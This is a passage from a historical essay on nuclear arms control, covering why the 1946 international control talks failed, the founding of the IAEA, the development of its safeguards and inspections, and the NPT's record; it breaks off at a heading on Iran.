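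Even in 1946, a rough calculation could have shown that the Soviet Union could afford a bomb if it made one a priority. Zaidi and Dafoe report an estimate by the researcher Carl Shulman that Soviet economic output that year, though the country was poor and war-damaged, was about fourteen times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project.

Officials also relied on the bomb to protect Western Europe from the much larger Soviet army, but the United States had very few bombs. In January 1946 a planning committee listed 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that the air force would need 196 bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the country had about seven. The planners did not know this, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true figure in 1947.

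Baruch summed up the mood when he said that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, since "we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in Williams). If he had known that the monopoly would last only four years, he might have seen more value in an agreement. He might also have seen war as more urgent, because America would have had a reason to use the bomb before the Soviets had one.

### Why inspection was dangerous for both sides

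Even if both leaders had wanted a deal, they would have needed a way to check it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why this can be impossible. A state can always prove that it is not cheating by letting in enough inspectors, but it holds back because they will see other things as well. The paper rejects the usual explanation, that states avoid arms control because they fear secret cheating.

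In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period, arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watcher detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which rises as the first state opens itself to inspection. A deal saves the two sides a total of *S*, the cost of an arms race or a war. The state that might arm can be trusted to keep the deal if

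*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here *W* is what the state could expect once it had the new weapon, *V* is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and *δ* is the weight it gives to the future. The left side is the chance that the watcher finds out, multiplied by the most it can take away. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

In an example with invented numbers, *S* is 10, *λ* is 10%, the cost of arming is zero, and the future matters almost as much as the present. Inspectors then need to catch a failed attempt only about 11% of the time if the new weapon is worth 20 to the cheater, but about 56% of the time if it is worth 60. So the more a weapon changes the balance of power, the more open the inspected state has to be.

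A state that lets inspectors in also puts itself at risk, because they learn where its weapons plants are, how well its army guards them and how far the work has got. Past some point, the watching state would do better to attack, or to race ahead, than to keep the deal. The inspected state can foresee this and will refuse to let the inspectors in. No deal is possible if one side needs more openness to be reassured than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they expect it to be worst for closed states, which have the most to hide.

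They do not examine the talks of 1946, but it is hard to think of a more severe example. A first Soviet bomb would have transformed the balance of power, so the Americans needed to be very sure that the Soviets were not building one. They had no satellites and few sources inside the Soviet Union, so the only way to be sure was to send people to look. But American war planners were also struggling to choose targets because they did not know where Soviet plants were, and geologists and inspectors who could travel freely around the country would have solved that problem. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence.

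The Americans also had something to hide, since they had only about seven bombs. Under their plan, other countries would not have seen how small the stockpile was until near the end. Britain had resisted arms inspections in the 1930s partly because they would have revealed a similar weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

One way around the trade-off is a neutral inspector who reports whether a state is complying and keeps everything else secret. The Atomic Development Authority could have done this, but only if both sides trusted it. Skobeltsyn, the physicist who wanted his government to take verification seriously, expected that any such body would in reality be American. His suspicion was plausible. Coe and Vaynman describe how the CIA later infiltrated United Nations inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to coordinate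 with people plotting a coup.

Another way is to design inspections that reveal less. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet negotiators gave up on searches anywhere at any time. The Americans instead devised a sensor for one missile factory that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. The Acheson-Lilienthal ban on mines outside the Authority would also have left inspectors with less to find out, but they would still have had to travel all over the Soviet Union to look for secret mines.

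Stalin might have refused even harmless inspections because he wanted his own bomb, so the trade-off may not have decided the outcome. In the model, the other side can overcome such a desire by offering enough in return, but Washington was offering much less than that.

### Did American choices lose a real chance?

Several historians have laid much of the blame on the United States. Martin Sherwin, in *A World Destroyed* (1975), traced the problem to 1944, when Roosevelt chose Churchill's policy of secrecy over Bohr's advice. Articles by Bernstein (1974) and Larry Gerber (1982) stressed how far American proposals in 1945 and 1946 protected American advantages.

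In the strongest version of their case, the United States could have told Stalin about the bomb before using it, and would have lost little by doing so. It could have tried private talks in September 1945, when the Soviet programme was only weeks into its crash phase. In 1946 it could have stopped making bombs during the negotiations, set a date for destroying those it had, dropped the clause on the veto and sent a negotiator who badly wanted an agreement. Bohr, Stimson, Acheson and Wallace argued for parts of this at the time, so these counterfactuals are more plausible than most. Stalin accepted inspection on paper after a few months of criticism, and he might have conceded more if the American terms had been better.

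I don't think the case shows that the two governments could have agreed on control. Each of these steps would have made the American offer fairer, but none would have made it safe for Stalin to admit inspectors or for Truman to do without them. Bernstein himself concluded that neither government would take the risks the other required.

In *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that the bomb left no room for partial cooperation, because a half-measure would protect neither side if the other cheated. Cooperation had to be total, and they consider Washington and Moscow about the least likely governments in history to manage it. In their account, Truman began his presidency more open to working with the Soviet Union than Roosevelt had been at the end, but found after the spy revelations that doing so would ruin him politically. If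 they are right, the two governments would not have reached an agreement even if Roosevelt had lived.

Zaidi and Dafoe reach a similar verdict, calling the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policy would have changed the result. In their view it would have taken something much larger:

- a Soviet Union willing to accept a junior place in the world;
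- fewer conflicts between the two powers in Europe and Asia;
- rough equality between them in both atomic and conventional forces;
- leaders who worried far more about a long arms race;
- an American attack or threat that stopped the Soviet programme.

Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, at times a pacifist, also called for threatening war. A successful threat or attack would have left one country in sole control of the bomb, the outcome that international control was meant to prevent. Success was also unlikely. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, it did not know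 where to drop them, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in reply. The American public was also tired of war and wanted its soldiers home.

"Overdetermined" may still be too strong. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that the causes they list were connected, and that the inspection problem produced some of the confusion and weak support they count separately. They also rely mainly on American histories because there is less work on the Soviet side. Their verdict is most convincing on full control, with an international body running the mines and plants. It applies less to smaller steps, such as an earlier disclosure to Stalin or a quiet exchange between the three wartime allies. Those steps were possible, but a handful of people decided against them, and no one knows whether they would have slowed the arms race.

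Recent scholarship makes Truman look more willing to control the bomb than he once did. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, presents a president who detested the weapon. According to Ross's review, *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (2026), Wellerstein argues that Truman did not fully understand what he was authorising until after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and then hoped that neither an arms race nor a Cold War was inevitable. Wellerstein counts Baruch's appointment among Truman's mistakes, many of them made under anti-communist pressure at home. This account is compatible with the pessimists' view, because Truman could hate the bomb and still choose a negotiator to please the Senate, and his feelings did not solve the problem of inspection. Ross also finds that the book covers the years from 1945 to 1950 more briskly than the bombings or Korea,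 so it may not change many minds about the talks.

A change of leader in Moscow might have mattered more. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, including a change of leadership, can make arms control between rivals possible. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Stalin was in his mid-sixties, so his death then is easy to imagine, but its effects would have been too large for anyone to trace with confidence. He lived until March 1953, by which time the Soviet Union had the bomb.

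## How was the IAEA founded during the Cold War?

When Stalin died in March 1953, Dwight Eisenhower had been president for six weeks. The plans of 1946 could no longer work, because either superpower could by then have hidden fissile material that no inspector would find, and nobody could have verified a ban on bombs. Eisenhower still wanted some way to begin. As Fischer recounts in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), his proposal grew out of a speech meant to warn Americans about the arms race. The first drafts described little but catastrophe. In September Eisenhower had the more hopeful idea of a common pool of fissile material, which the nuclear powers would supply and every country could use for peaceful purposes.

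### A bank for fissile material

Eisenhower proposed a new international atomic agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in a speech now known as "Atoms for Peace". Countries with stockpiles would give the agency uranium and fissile material. It would keep them in a "bank", safe from seizure, and distribute them for medicine, farming and above all electricity in regions short of power. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956), one of Eisenhower's four aims was to start reducing the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles, since material held in the bank could not be used in bombs.

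Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, but countries could begin without first agreeing on worldwide inspection, the issue on which the 1946 negotiations had failed. He did not explain how the agency would stop a country from making bombs with what it received.

In April 1954 Vyacheslav Molotov, again the Soviet foreign minister, told the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, that small contributions to a bank of nuclear material would not reduce anyone's arsenal. He added that reactors produce bomb material as they run, so spreading them could increase the world's supply. He wanted governments to renounce the use of nuclear weapons before they set up such a bank.

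Molotov was right about reactors, and Fischer quotes the American diplomat Gerard Smith, who had to explain to a doubtful Dulles that Molotov had received better technical advice. When the Soviets asked how Washington proposed to stop the spread of bomb material, Smith and his colleagues could offer no better answer than that "ways could be found".

### How Moscow came to join

On 1 May 1954 the Americans replied that they had never meant the agency as a way to control atomic weapons, which was hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's speech. They also said they would go ahead with other countries if the Soviet Union stayed out, and Dulles repeated this to the General Assembly in September. Britain, Canada and France joined the drafting, followed by Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal, which were included because they produced uranium.

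A bank had little point without Soviet contributions, because it would have drawn down only Western stocks. The Americans now leaned towards a clearing house that would match countries wanting material with countries willing to supply it.

The Soviet position then changed in steps. In November 1954 Moscow dropped its demand for a pledge about weapons before any talks on peaceful uses. In July 1955 it joined the negotiations and offered the agency 50 kg of uranium-235, diluted too much to be used in a bomb. That October it accepted the Western draft as a starting point, asked for an inspectorate that would respect national sovereignty, and proposed a meeting of experts. Washington sent out its own invitations to the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. According to the State Department history, it did so to keep Moscow from taking the lead.

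The enlarged group of twelve met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956 and agreed on most of what became the Statute, the agency's founding treaty. The State Department's *Working Level Meeting on the Draft Statute* (1956) reports a unanimous vote, although Australia, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union kept reservations on particular clauses.

### Why agreement was possible this time

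A Soviet refusal had prevented the creation of an international body in 1946, but in 1954 it would have left the Soviet Union outside an agency of Western countries that handed out reactor fuel, training and advice. Soviet leaders did not want the United States to dominate the peaceful use of atomic energy around the world, and they saw the agency as a source of political influence and scientific contacts. The timing fits this explanation, since Moscow dropped its main condition two months after Dulles told the General Assembly that he would go ahead with the agency.

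Both superpowers also had much less to lose than they would have had under the Atomic Development Authority. Both now had bombs, and the Statute did not require either to give any up or to open any plants to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore hardly arose.

Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), who had both advised the American negotiators, thought in *Atoms for Peace* that the United States and the Soviet Union might share an interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. They argued that the world was safer with three such states than with more than eighty.

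Other countries joined because they expected to benefit. In August 1955 some 1,500 delegates met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy, the first scientific meeting Soviet scientists had been able to attend abroad since the war. Its president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, had already promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Governments also expected uranium to stay scarce and the agency to be a good source of it. Their willingness to accept inspection therefore rested partly on forecasts that proved wrong, and they might have been less willing to accept the same terms ten years later.

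Fischer doubts that any of this could have happened in Stalin's last years, which fits Vaynman's argument about changes of leader. But Stalin's successors still turned the proposal down for more than a year after his death, so the change of leader may have been necessary but not sufficient.

### Who would sit on the Board

The twelve governments gave most of the agency's power to a Board of Governors, which would approve projects, appoint inspectors and judge whether a country had broken its agreement. The General Conference, where every member had a vote, could approve the budget or send it back, but not rewrite it.

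Seats on the Board were therefore valuable, and each of the first eight drafting countries had wanted a permanent one. India's delegation worked out the formula that the twelve adopted, which divided 23 seats as follows:

- five for the countries most advanced in atomic technology, understood to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada;
- five for the most advanced country in each region that those five did not cover, understood to be Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia;
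- two for pairs of uranium producers that would take turns, Belgium with Portugal and Czechoslovakia with Poland;
- one for a supplier of technical help, expected to rotate among the Nordic countries;
- ten for countries that the General Conference would elect.

All twelve drafting countries got seats on the Board, nine continuously and three in alternate years. The outgoing Board would also fill the thirteen unelected seats, so its members would decide which countries were advanced enough to join them.

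South Africa qualified for its seat because it mined uranium, and the formula counted mining as part of atomic technology. A government that practised apartheid would hold the one guaranteed seat for Africa and the Middle East. When 82 countries met in New York in September 1956 to settle the text, several tried to give the region more seats. Liberia's amendment lost by 31 votes to 15. Another, from Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria, tied at 26 votes each, with 18 abstentions, and so fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The American and Soviet delegates both defended the formula. South Africa kept its seat until 1977.

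Poorer countries did gain some influence. The first Western draft gave the Board six elected seats out of 16, and the final text gave it ten out of 23. The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA* summarises research by the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who found that no earlier major international organisation had owed so much of its design to developing countries. Her best example is India, which wrote the formula for the Board and forced the conference's longest argument, over inspection.

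### How far inspectors could go

In any project the agency had assisted, its inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who worked with the material. The agency could also approve the design of a reactor, demand records and control how a country extracted plutonium from used fuel. Bechhoefer and Stein called these powers unprecedented.

But a member country accepted inspection only if it took help from the agency or asked to be inspected. Otherwise it owed little more than its share of the budget. Bechhoefer and Stein did not expect the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or Canada to ask for help in the foreseeable future, so inspectors would have no grounds to enter any country that had the bomb.

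The other countries accepted such wide powers partly because the alternative could be worse. The United States was already writing much the same rights into its agreements with individual countries, and some of them preferred international inspectors to American ones. The Soviet Union, however, asked the countries it helped only to promise peaceful use and return the spent fuel, so a government that disliked inspectors could seek Soviet help instead.

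If inspectors found a violation, the Board could stop the agency's help, report the country to the Security Council and demand the agency's material back, but it could not force the country to return it. At the Soviet Union's suggestion, the Statute also sent questions of international security to the Council, where the veto still applied. Fischer points out that Baruch had tried to prevent this.

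| Power | Atomic Development Authority (proposed 1946) | IAEA (1957) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Would own or control all of them | Could accept uranium that members offered |
| Plants that make fissile material | Would run all of them | Could build its own, but members kept theirs |
| Inspection | Anywhere, to find secret mines and plants | Only in projects it helped or was asked to inspect |
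| Existing bombs | The United States would give them up last | Outside its powers |
| Punishment | Fixed penalties, with no veto under Baruch's version | Loss of help and membership rights, and a report to the Security Council, with the veto |

### India's objection

Bhabha, who spoke for India in New York, argued that inspection would bind only the countries that needed help. Even among poorer countries it would be unequal, because those with their own uranium could avoid inspectors, unlike those that imported it. The obligations would also extend to any material made from what the agency supplied. If a country used the agency's uranium to make plutonium, and the plutonium to make more fuel, each generation of material would be inspected. A country that took help once, to start its programme, might therefore be inspected indefinitely.

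Bhabha objected most strongly to a clause that let the agency take charge of plutonium that a country had produced but did not yet need. He said this would put the economic future of countries in the hands of "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the Board. The Soviet delegate, Georgy Zarubin, agreed that controls on recipients alone violated their sovereignty, and said controls would be meaningful only if they also covered suppliers and came with a ban on nuclear weapons.

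The Americans replied that plutonium had few peaceful uses in 1956, so a country that stockpiled it could do little with it except make bombs. They added that many such stockpiles would threaten everyone.

India was right that the arrangement was unequal, and the United States did not deny this in its reply. But India's amendments would not have made it more equal. They would have exempted natural uranium and let recipients keep their plutonium, while leaving the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as free as before. India was also thinking of its own reactor, CIRUS, which would run on natural uranium. India's most consistent suggestion was that no country with a military programme should receive the agency's help, because help with civilian reactors would free that country's own material for weapons. This would have affected the great powers little, since they did not expect to need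 help.

France and Switzerland found the compromise. A country could keep as much plutonium as it needed for research and for reactors it had built or was building, under continued inspection. It would deposit the rest with the agency and could take it back when it had a use for it. Natural uranium stayed under safeguards. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, inspection had taken up about half of the conference's debates, and this settlement removed the last obstacle to a unanimous vote.

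### Adoption, and a fight in Washington

Sources give different totals for the countries that founded the agency because they count different things. The United States invited 87 countries to the conference, and 82 took part. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) reports that 81 countries adopted the Statute on 23 October 1956. Seventy signed it three days later, and the number of signatories reached 81 over the next three months. Only 26 had ratified it when it came into force on 29 July 1957.

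The Soviet Union signed even though it had lost an argument over the invitations, which went to the Nationalist government on Taiwan but not to communist China. That June, the N.Z. Press Association reported that the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and India got only a footnote recording their reservations.

Eisenhower still needed the Senate's consent because he submitted the Statute as a treaty, which requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. American law would also have let him ask both houses of Congress to approve it. Many members of Congress preferred that the United States supply uranium directly to friendly countries, so that none of it would reach the Soviet Union or its allies through an international agency.

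Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, recalls a "venal campaign by a small group" early in 1957 to stop ratification. He does not name the group, and he was not neutral, since he had helped negotiate the Statute. He suspects the campaign is why the State Department never published its delegation's report on the conference. The report credited many other countries for the Statute, which might have helped opponents of ratification.

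The Statute survived, and the IAEA's *History* dates the agency's official birth to Eisenhower's ratification on 29 July. Congress still got much of what it wanted, because the United States went on supplying most countries through direct agreements and the agency never became the bank that Eisenhower had described. That October the United States got Sterling Cole, the congressman who chaired the joint committee on atomic energy, appointed Director General, although many delegations had expected a scientist from a neutral country.

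### A success that left out the weapons

Bechhoefer thought the most important thing about the negotiations was that they succeeded. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* similarly calls it an "incredible feat" to have agreed on a mandate, a statute, a site and a staff in four years, in a world split between two blocs. Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* describes an unprecedented degree of cooperation between the superpowers. These assessments are fair when the negotiations are compared with the talks of 1946.

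The result looks much weaker when judged against Eisenhower's speech. He had wanted to start shrinking the stockpiles, but Bechhoefer and Stein conceded in 1957 that the agency would do little or nothing to reduce the arsenals of the three nuclear powers. *Turf Wars and Green Revolutions*, a more hostile account, holds that the agency's technical image hid its use as propaganda and that its wide membership created "an illusion of global norms and consensus". The Statute did place more constraints on weak states than on powerful ones.

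Leaving weapons out did not, however, prevent an achievable disarmament treaty. As long as Moscow insisted on dealing with weapons first, there was no agreement on anything. The nearest alternative was a Western proposal of July 1956 to put all newly made fissile material to peaceful uses under international controls. It would have brought inspectors into the superpowers' own plants, but it would also have frozen an American lead in bomb material, so the Soviet Union had good reason to refuse.

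The greater drawback was that the agency would spread the knowledge and equipment that Molotov had warned about. American officials saw this before the conference. John Hall, who ran international affairs at the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the United States should abandon Atoms for Peace. He decided that it should not, because other suppliers would step in and take less care. This argument suited the United States, which wanted the customers, but Soviet terms for reactors suggest that it had some merit.

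Roehrlich argues that promoting atomic energy also made the IAEA stronger, because it let scientists from hostile countries work together and gave diplomats a place to seek solutions in a crisis. Reviewing her book for RJISSF, a forum on international security, one reviewer puts more weight on the agency's effort to become the main supplier of radioactive materials, standards and guidelines. The two views are compatible, since governments had more reason to stay in an agency that supplied something they needed.

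The Statute also proved easier to extend than its critics expected. At the conference, Thailand proposed that a country could ask the agency to inspect any of that country's atomic activities, even those that had received no help. Fischer thinks the United States was behind the idea. Some delegates found it naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected, and the drafting committee did not bother to work out who would pay. The clause later gave the agency a legal basis for inspections under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

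## What did the IAEA go on to constrain?

The new agency had wide inspection powers but almost nothing to inspect. Its first case came in 1959, when Canada supplied uranium through it for JRR-3, a Japanese research reactor, and the staff wrote rules for that one reactor. By the end of the century, the agency was responsible for checking all the peaceful nuclear material in well over a hundred countries. In some of them, its inspectors could also visit places where the government had declared no such material. Inspectors never gained similar powers in the countries that had nuclear weapons.

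### From one reactor to whole countries

In January 1961 the Board approved the first general system of safeguards, the agency's term for its accounting and inspection. The system covered reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, along with their fuel, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020). A country promised not to use the items named in an agreement for any military purpose, and inspectors checked only those items. Inspectors began work in 1962 in Japan, Finland and the Congo, and at four reactors the United States had volunteered.

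The rules called for a review after two years, the kind of provision Collingridge would later recommend. By then more countries were planning large reactors to make electricity. The Board extended the system to these reactors in 1964, as an addendum to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1961) records. The Board added reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and fuel factories in 1968. Supplier countries that had been sending their own inspectors abroad began to hand inspections over to the agency. The Soviet Union, an early critic of safeguards, started to support them in about 1963.

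Fear that many more countries would build bombs then led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Ireland raised the danger at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on it in 1961. China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a treaty in 1965 and presented identical drafts in August 1967, but left the article on inspection blank. They filled it in over the following months, and the NPT came into force in March 1970.

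The treaty was a bargain between unequal parties. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Inspectors would check the promise not to acquire weapons, but the treaty set no deadline for the disarmament promise and gave nobody the job of checking it.

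Inspecting everything in a country required a new kind of agreement, later called "full-scope" or "comprehensive". Nearly 50 countries negotiated the model text in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971. Those with large nuclear industries, such as West Germany and Japan, worried that inspectors would raise their costs and learn commercial secrets. The Statute had given inspectors almost unlimited access to the projects they inspected. The new agreements let them check far more material, but confined routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants.

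India's nuclear test of May 1974 led to smaller changes in the rules. India made the plutonium in CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor that its diplomats had been protecting at the 1956 conference. The reactor was not under IAEA safeguards. Canada had relied on an Indian promise of peaceful use, and India called the device a peaceful explosive. The agency's older agreements banned only military purposes, so another country could have made the same argument. Carlson and colleagues describe how the agency then rewrote the standard promise in its agreements to rule out any nuclear explosive. The main supplier countries also began meeting to agree on conditions for exports. None of this bound India's programme, because India had refused to join the NPT.

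### How nuclear accounting works

Inspectors check a plant much as auditors check a warehouse. They divide it into areas and calculate, for each area over a set period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

A large gap may mean that someone has removed material. Inspectors also count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits. They need only find that the agency cannot verify where missing material went, not prove that it went into a bomb.

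The agency bases its inspection goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If that much material goes missing, inspectors aim to detect it within the time a country would need to turn it into a weapon. The goal is to do so within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

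Accounting works best at an ordinary power reactor, where the fuel comes in large, countable pieces. It is much weaker at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium flows through pipes in solution and every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The error can then reach 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so someone could take enough for a bomb without producing a suspicious gap. Experts advising the agency recognised that at the largest plants, accounting alone could not detect the loss of one significant quantity over a year.

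The other weakness is that inspectors cannot audit material that a country never declared. The agency knew in the 1970s that a country might run a separate, secret programme. Its officials thought inspectors would have no signs to look for, and that governments would never accept "inspectors roaming around in sovereign States". They expected other countries' intelligence services to find any hidden plants and tell the agency.

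### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Doubts about this arrangement were public well before it failed. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under safeguards. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), the attack raised the question of whether inspectors would have noticed any misuse in time, and Americans who had recently worked as inspectors joined the public debate. The agency did not gain new powers as a result.

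Ten years later, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors extensive access to the country. They found secret uranium enrichment work, reprocessing experiments and a bomb design. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had a full-scope safeguards agreement, but earlier inspections of its declared sites had not detected the programme.

In 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the agency could demand a "special inspection" anywhere in a country with a full-scope agreement if it had reason to suspect hidden nuclear work. The agency demanded one in North Korea in February 1993, after finding evidence of undeclared plutonium, but North Korea refused. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the violation, but the other powers could not agree on how to stop it.

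Some improvements needed no new law, such as taking environmental samples at declared plants and inspecting without notice. For the rest, the Board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including nuclear-related manufacturing and trade, and let inspectors visit relevant sites that hold no declared material. The protocol is voluntary, and by 2020 it was in force in 136 countries, including 54 of the 63 that had both a full-scope agreement and nuclear facilities.

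Mayhew (2023) finds that much, but not all, of this evolution was reactive. Countries with little nuclear material had been able to suspend most of their obligations, and in 2005 the Board tightened the terms without a scandal forcing it to. Twenty years later, 15 countries still had the old terms, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

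Governments also resisted some of the agency's growth. From 2012, several countries objected to a new method in which staff assessed a country's programme as a whole and chose inspections based on that assessment. They feared it would lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions. After two years of argument, the General Conference accepted the method on condition that the agency stay within existing agreements and consult the countries concerned.

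The IAEA was weak at its founding but grew stronger without a new Statute. This was easiest where the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, shared the goal of keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

### A bank with few customers

Eisenhower's bank, one of the agency's intended roles, hardly grew because uranium was cheap and a country that dealt directly with Washington could get a reactor, fuel, training and sometimes a grant in one package. A direct deal also won the supplier a customer and political influence. If the agency had handled the sale, the supplier would have had to share that influence with the Board.

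*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. It found that suppliers mostly used them for strategic ends, such as strengthening allies or the enemies of their enemies, and that concern about proliferation explained very little. The IAEA eventually opened a small reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan in 2019, but only as a last resort for countries whose normal supply has failed.

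### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) used the same agreements to test a version of Molotov's warning about spreading reactors. He compared countries year by year to see whether those with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire a bomb. In a simple comparison, countries with at least one agreement were about 500% more likely to start a programme. The association held when he controlled for other causes, and even training scientists or supplying a research reactor appeared to raise the risk.

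The 500% increase was from a low base. The data include only fifteen programme starts, in 0.22% of the country-years, and even after the increase, the chance that a country would start a programme in any given year remained below 1%. With so few cases, a handful of countries could also have a large effect on the result.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's technical assistance, which earlier studies had left out. They found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. If the relationship is causal, the agency's promotion of atomic energy partly undermined its inspections.

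But countries may seek civilian nuclear help because they already want a bomb, in which case the help is a sign of the danger rather than its cause. Fuhrmann's own work on suppliers strengthens this objection. If suppliers favoured the enemies of their enemies, they were helping countries in dangerous regions, which had more reason than most to want a bomb. Statistical controls for past conflicts remove only part of this problem.

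Fuhrmann replies that leaders need not have wanted a bomb when they accepted the help. Civilian training and equipment make a bomb look cheaper and more achievable, so a leader who later faces a threat is more tempted to start building one. The association was stronger for countries that also had military disputes, which fits this argument. Four scholars challenged the article in a published exchange, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's research points to a narrower danger, the transfer of bomb designs and of plants for enrichment or reprocessing.

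Other researchers doubt that civilian programmes increase the risk overall. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) accepts that these programmes give a country more technical capacity, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Hymans (2011) goes further, using the case of Yugoslavia to argue that civilian cooperation may often have hampered developing countries' capacity to build weapons.

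These findings conflict less than they seem to, because receiving a research reactor and advice in the 1950s is different from running a large power industry under full-scope safeguards. The evidence supports Molotov's warning most strongly for fuel-cycle technology and least for power reactors whose owners depend on foreign fuel.

### Did the NPT work?

Selection also complicates any test of the NPT, but here it makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Countries that had no interest in a bomb gave up little by joining, so members would have built fewer bombs even if the treaty had done nothing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by using countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to commit itself. They then compared members with similar non-members and found that members were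 still less likely to pursue weapons.

This is better evidence than a count of members and bombs, but a country's general attitude to treaties may reveal little about how badly it wants a bomb. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined and then worked on weapons in secret.

Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. In 2026 nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991.

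The treaty and the agency don't account for the whole difference. Kennedy was warning of a possibility while seeking a ban on nuclear tests, so his numbers were not a neutral forecast. American alliances gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs, and Washington pressed Taiwan and South Korea to stop pursuing them. Inspections helped this pressure work by giving governments a way to show that they had complied.

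### What the five recognised powers kept

The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The treaty did not require them to give up any bombs or stop making more. The world's stock of warheads grew from about 38,000 in 1970 to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals after the Cold War under treaties that the IAEA did not run.

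The five nuclear powers also accept some inspections, on very different terms. Each chooses which civilian facilities to offer and can withdraw them whenever it likes. When money is short, the agency usually cuts these inspections first. Carlson and colleagues say one purpose of the inspections was to let the nuclear powers appreciate, to a limited extent, the burden that others bore.

Limiting the spread of weapons is therefore different from limiting concentrated control over them. The NPT helped keep the number of nuclear powers small, which probably made the world safer, but it did so by placing binding limits on the other states.

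Non-nuclear countries had one good opportunity to demand more, in 1995, when the NPT's original 25-year term ended and its members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely in return for political promises that included a treaty banning nuclear tests. The test ban treaty has still not come into force, and non-nuclear countries can no longer threaten to let the NPT expire.

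### Iran and the 2026 review conference

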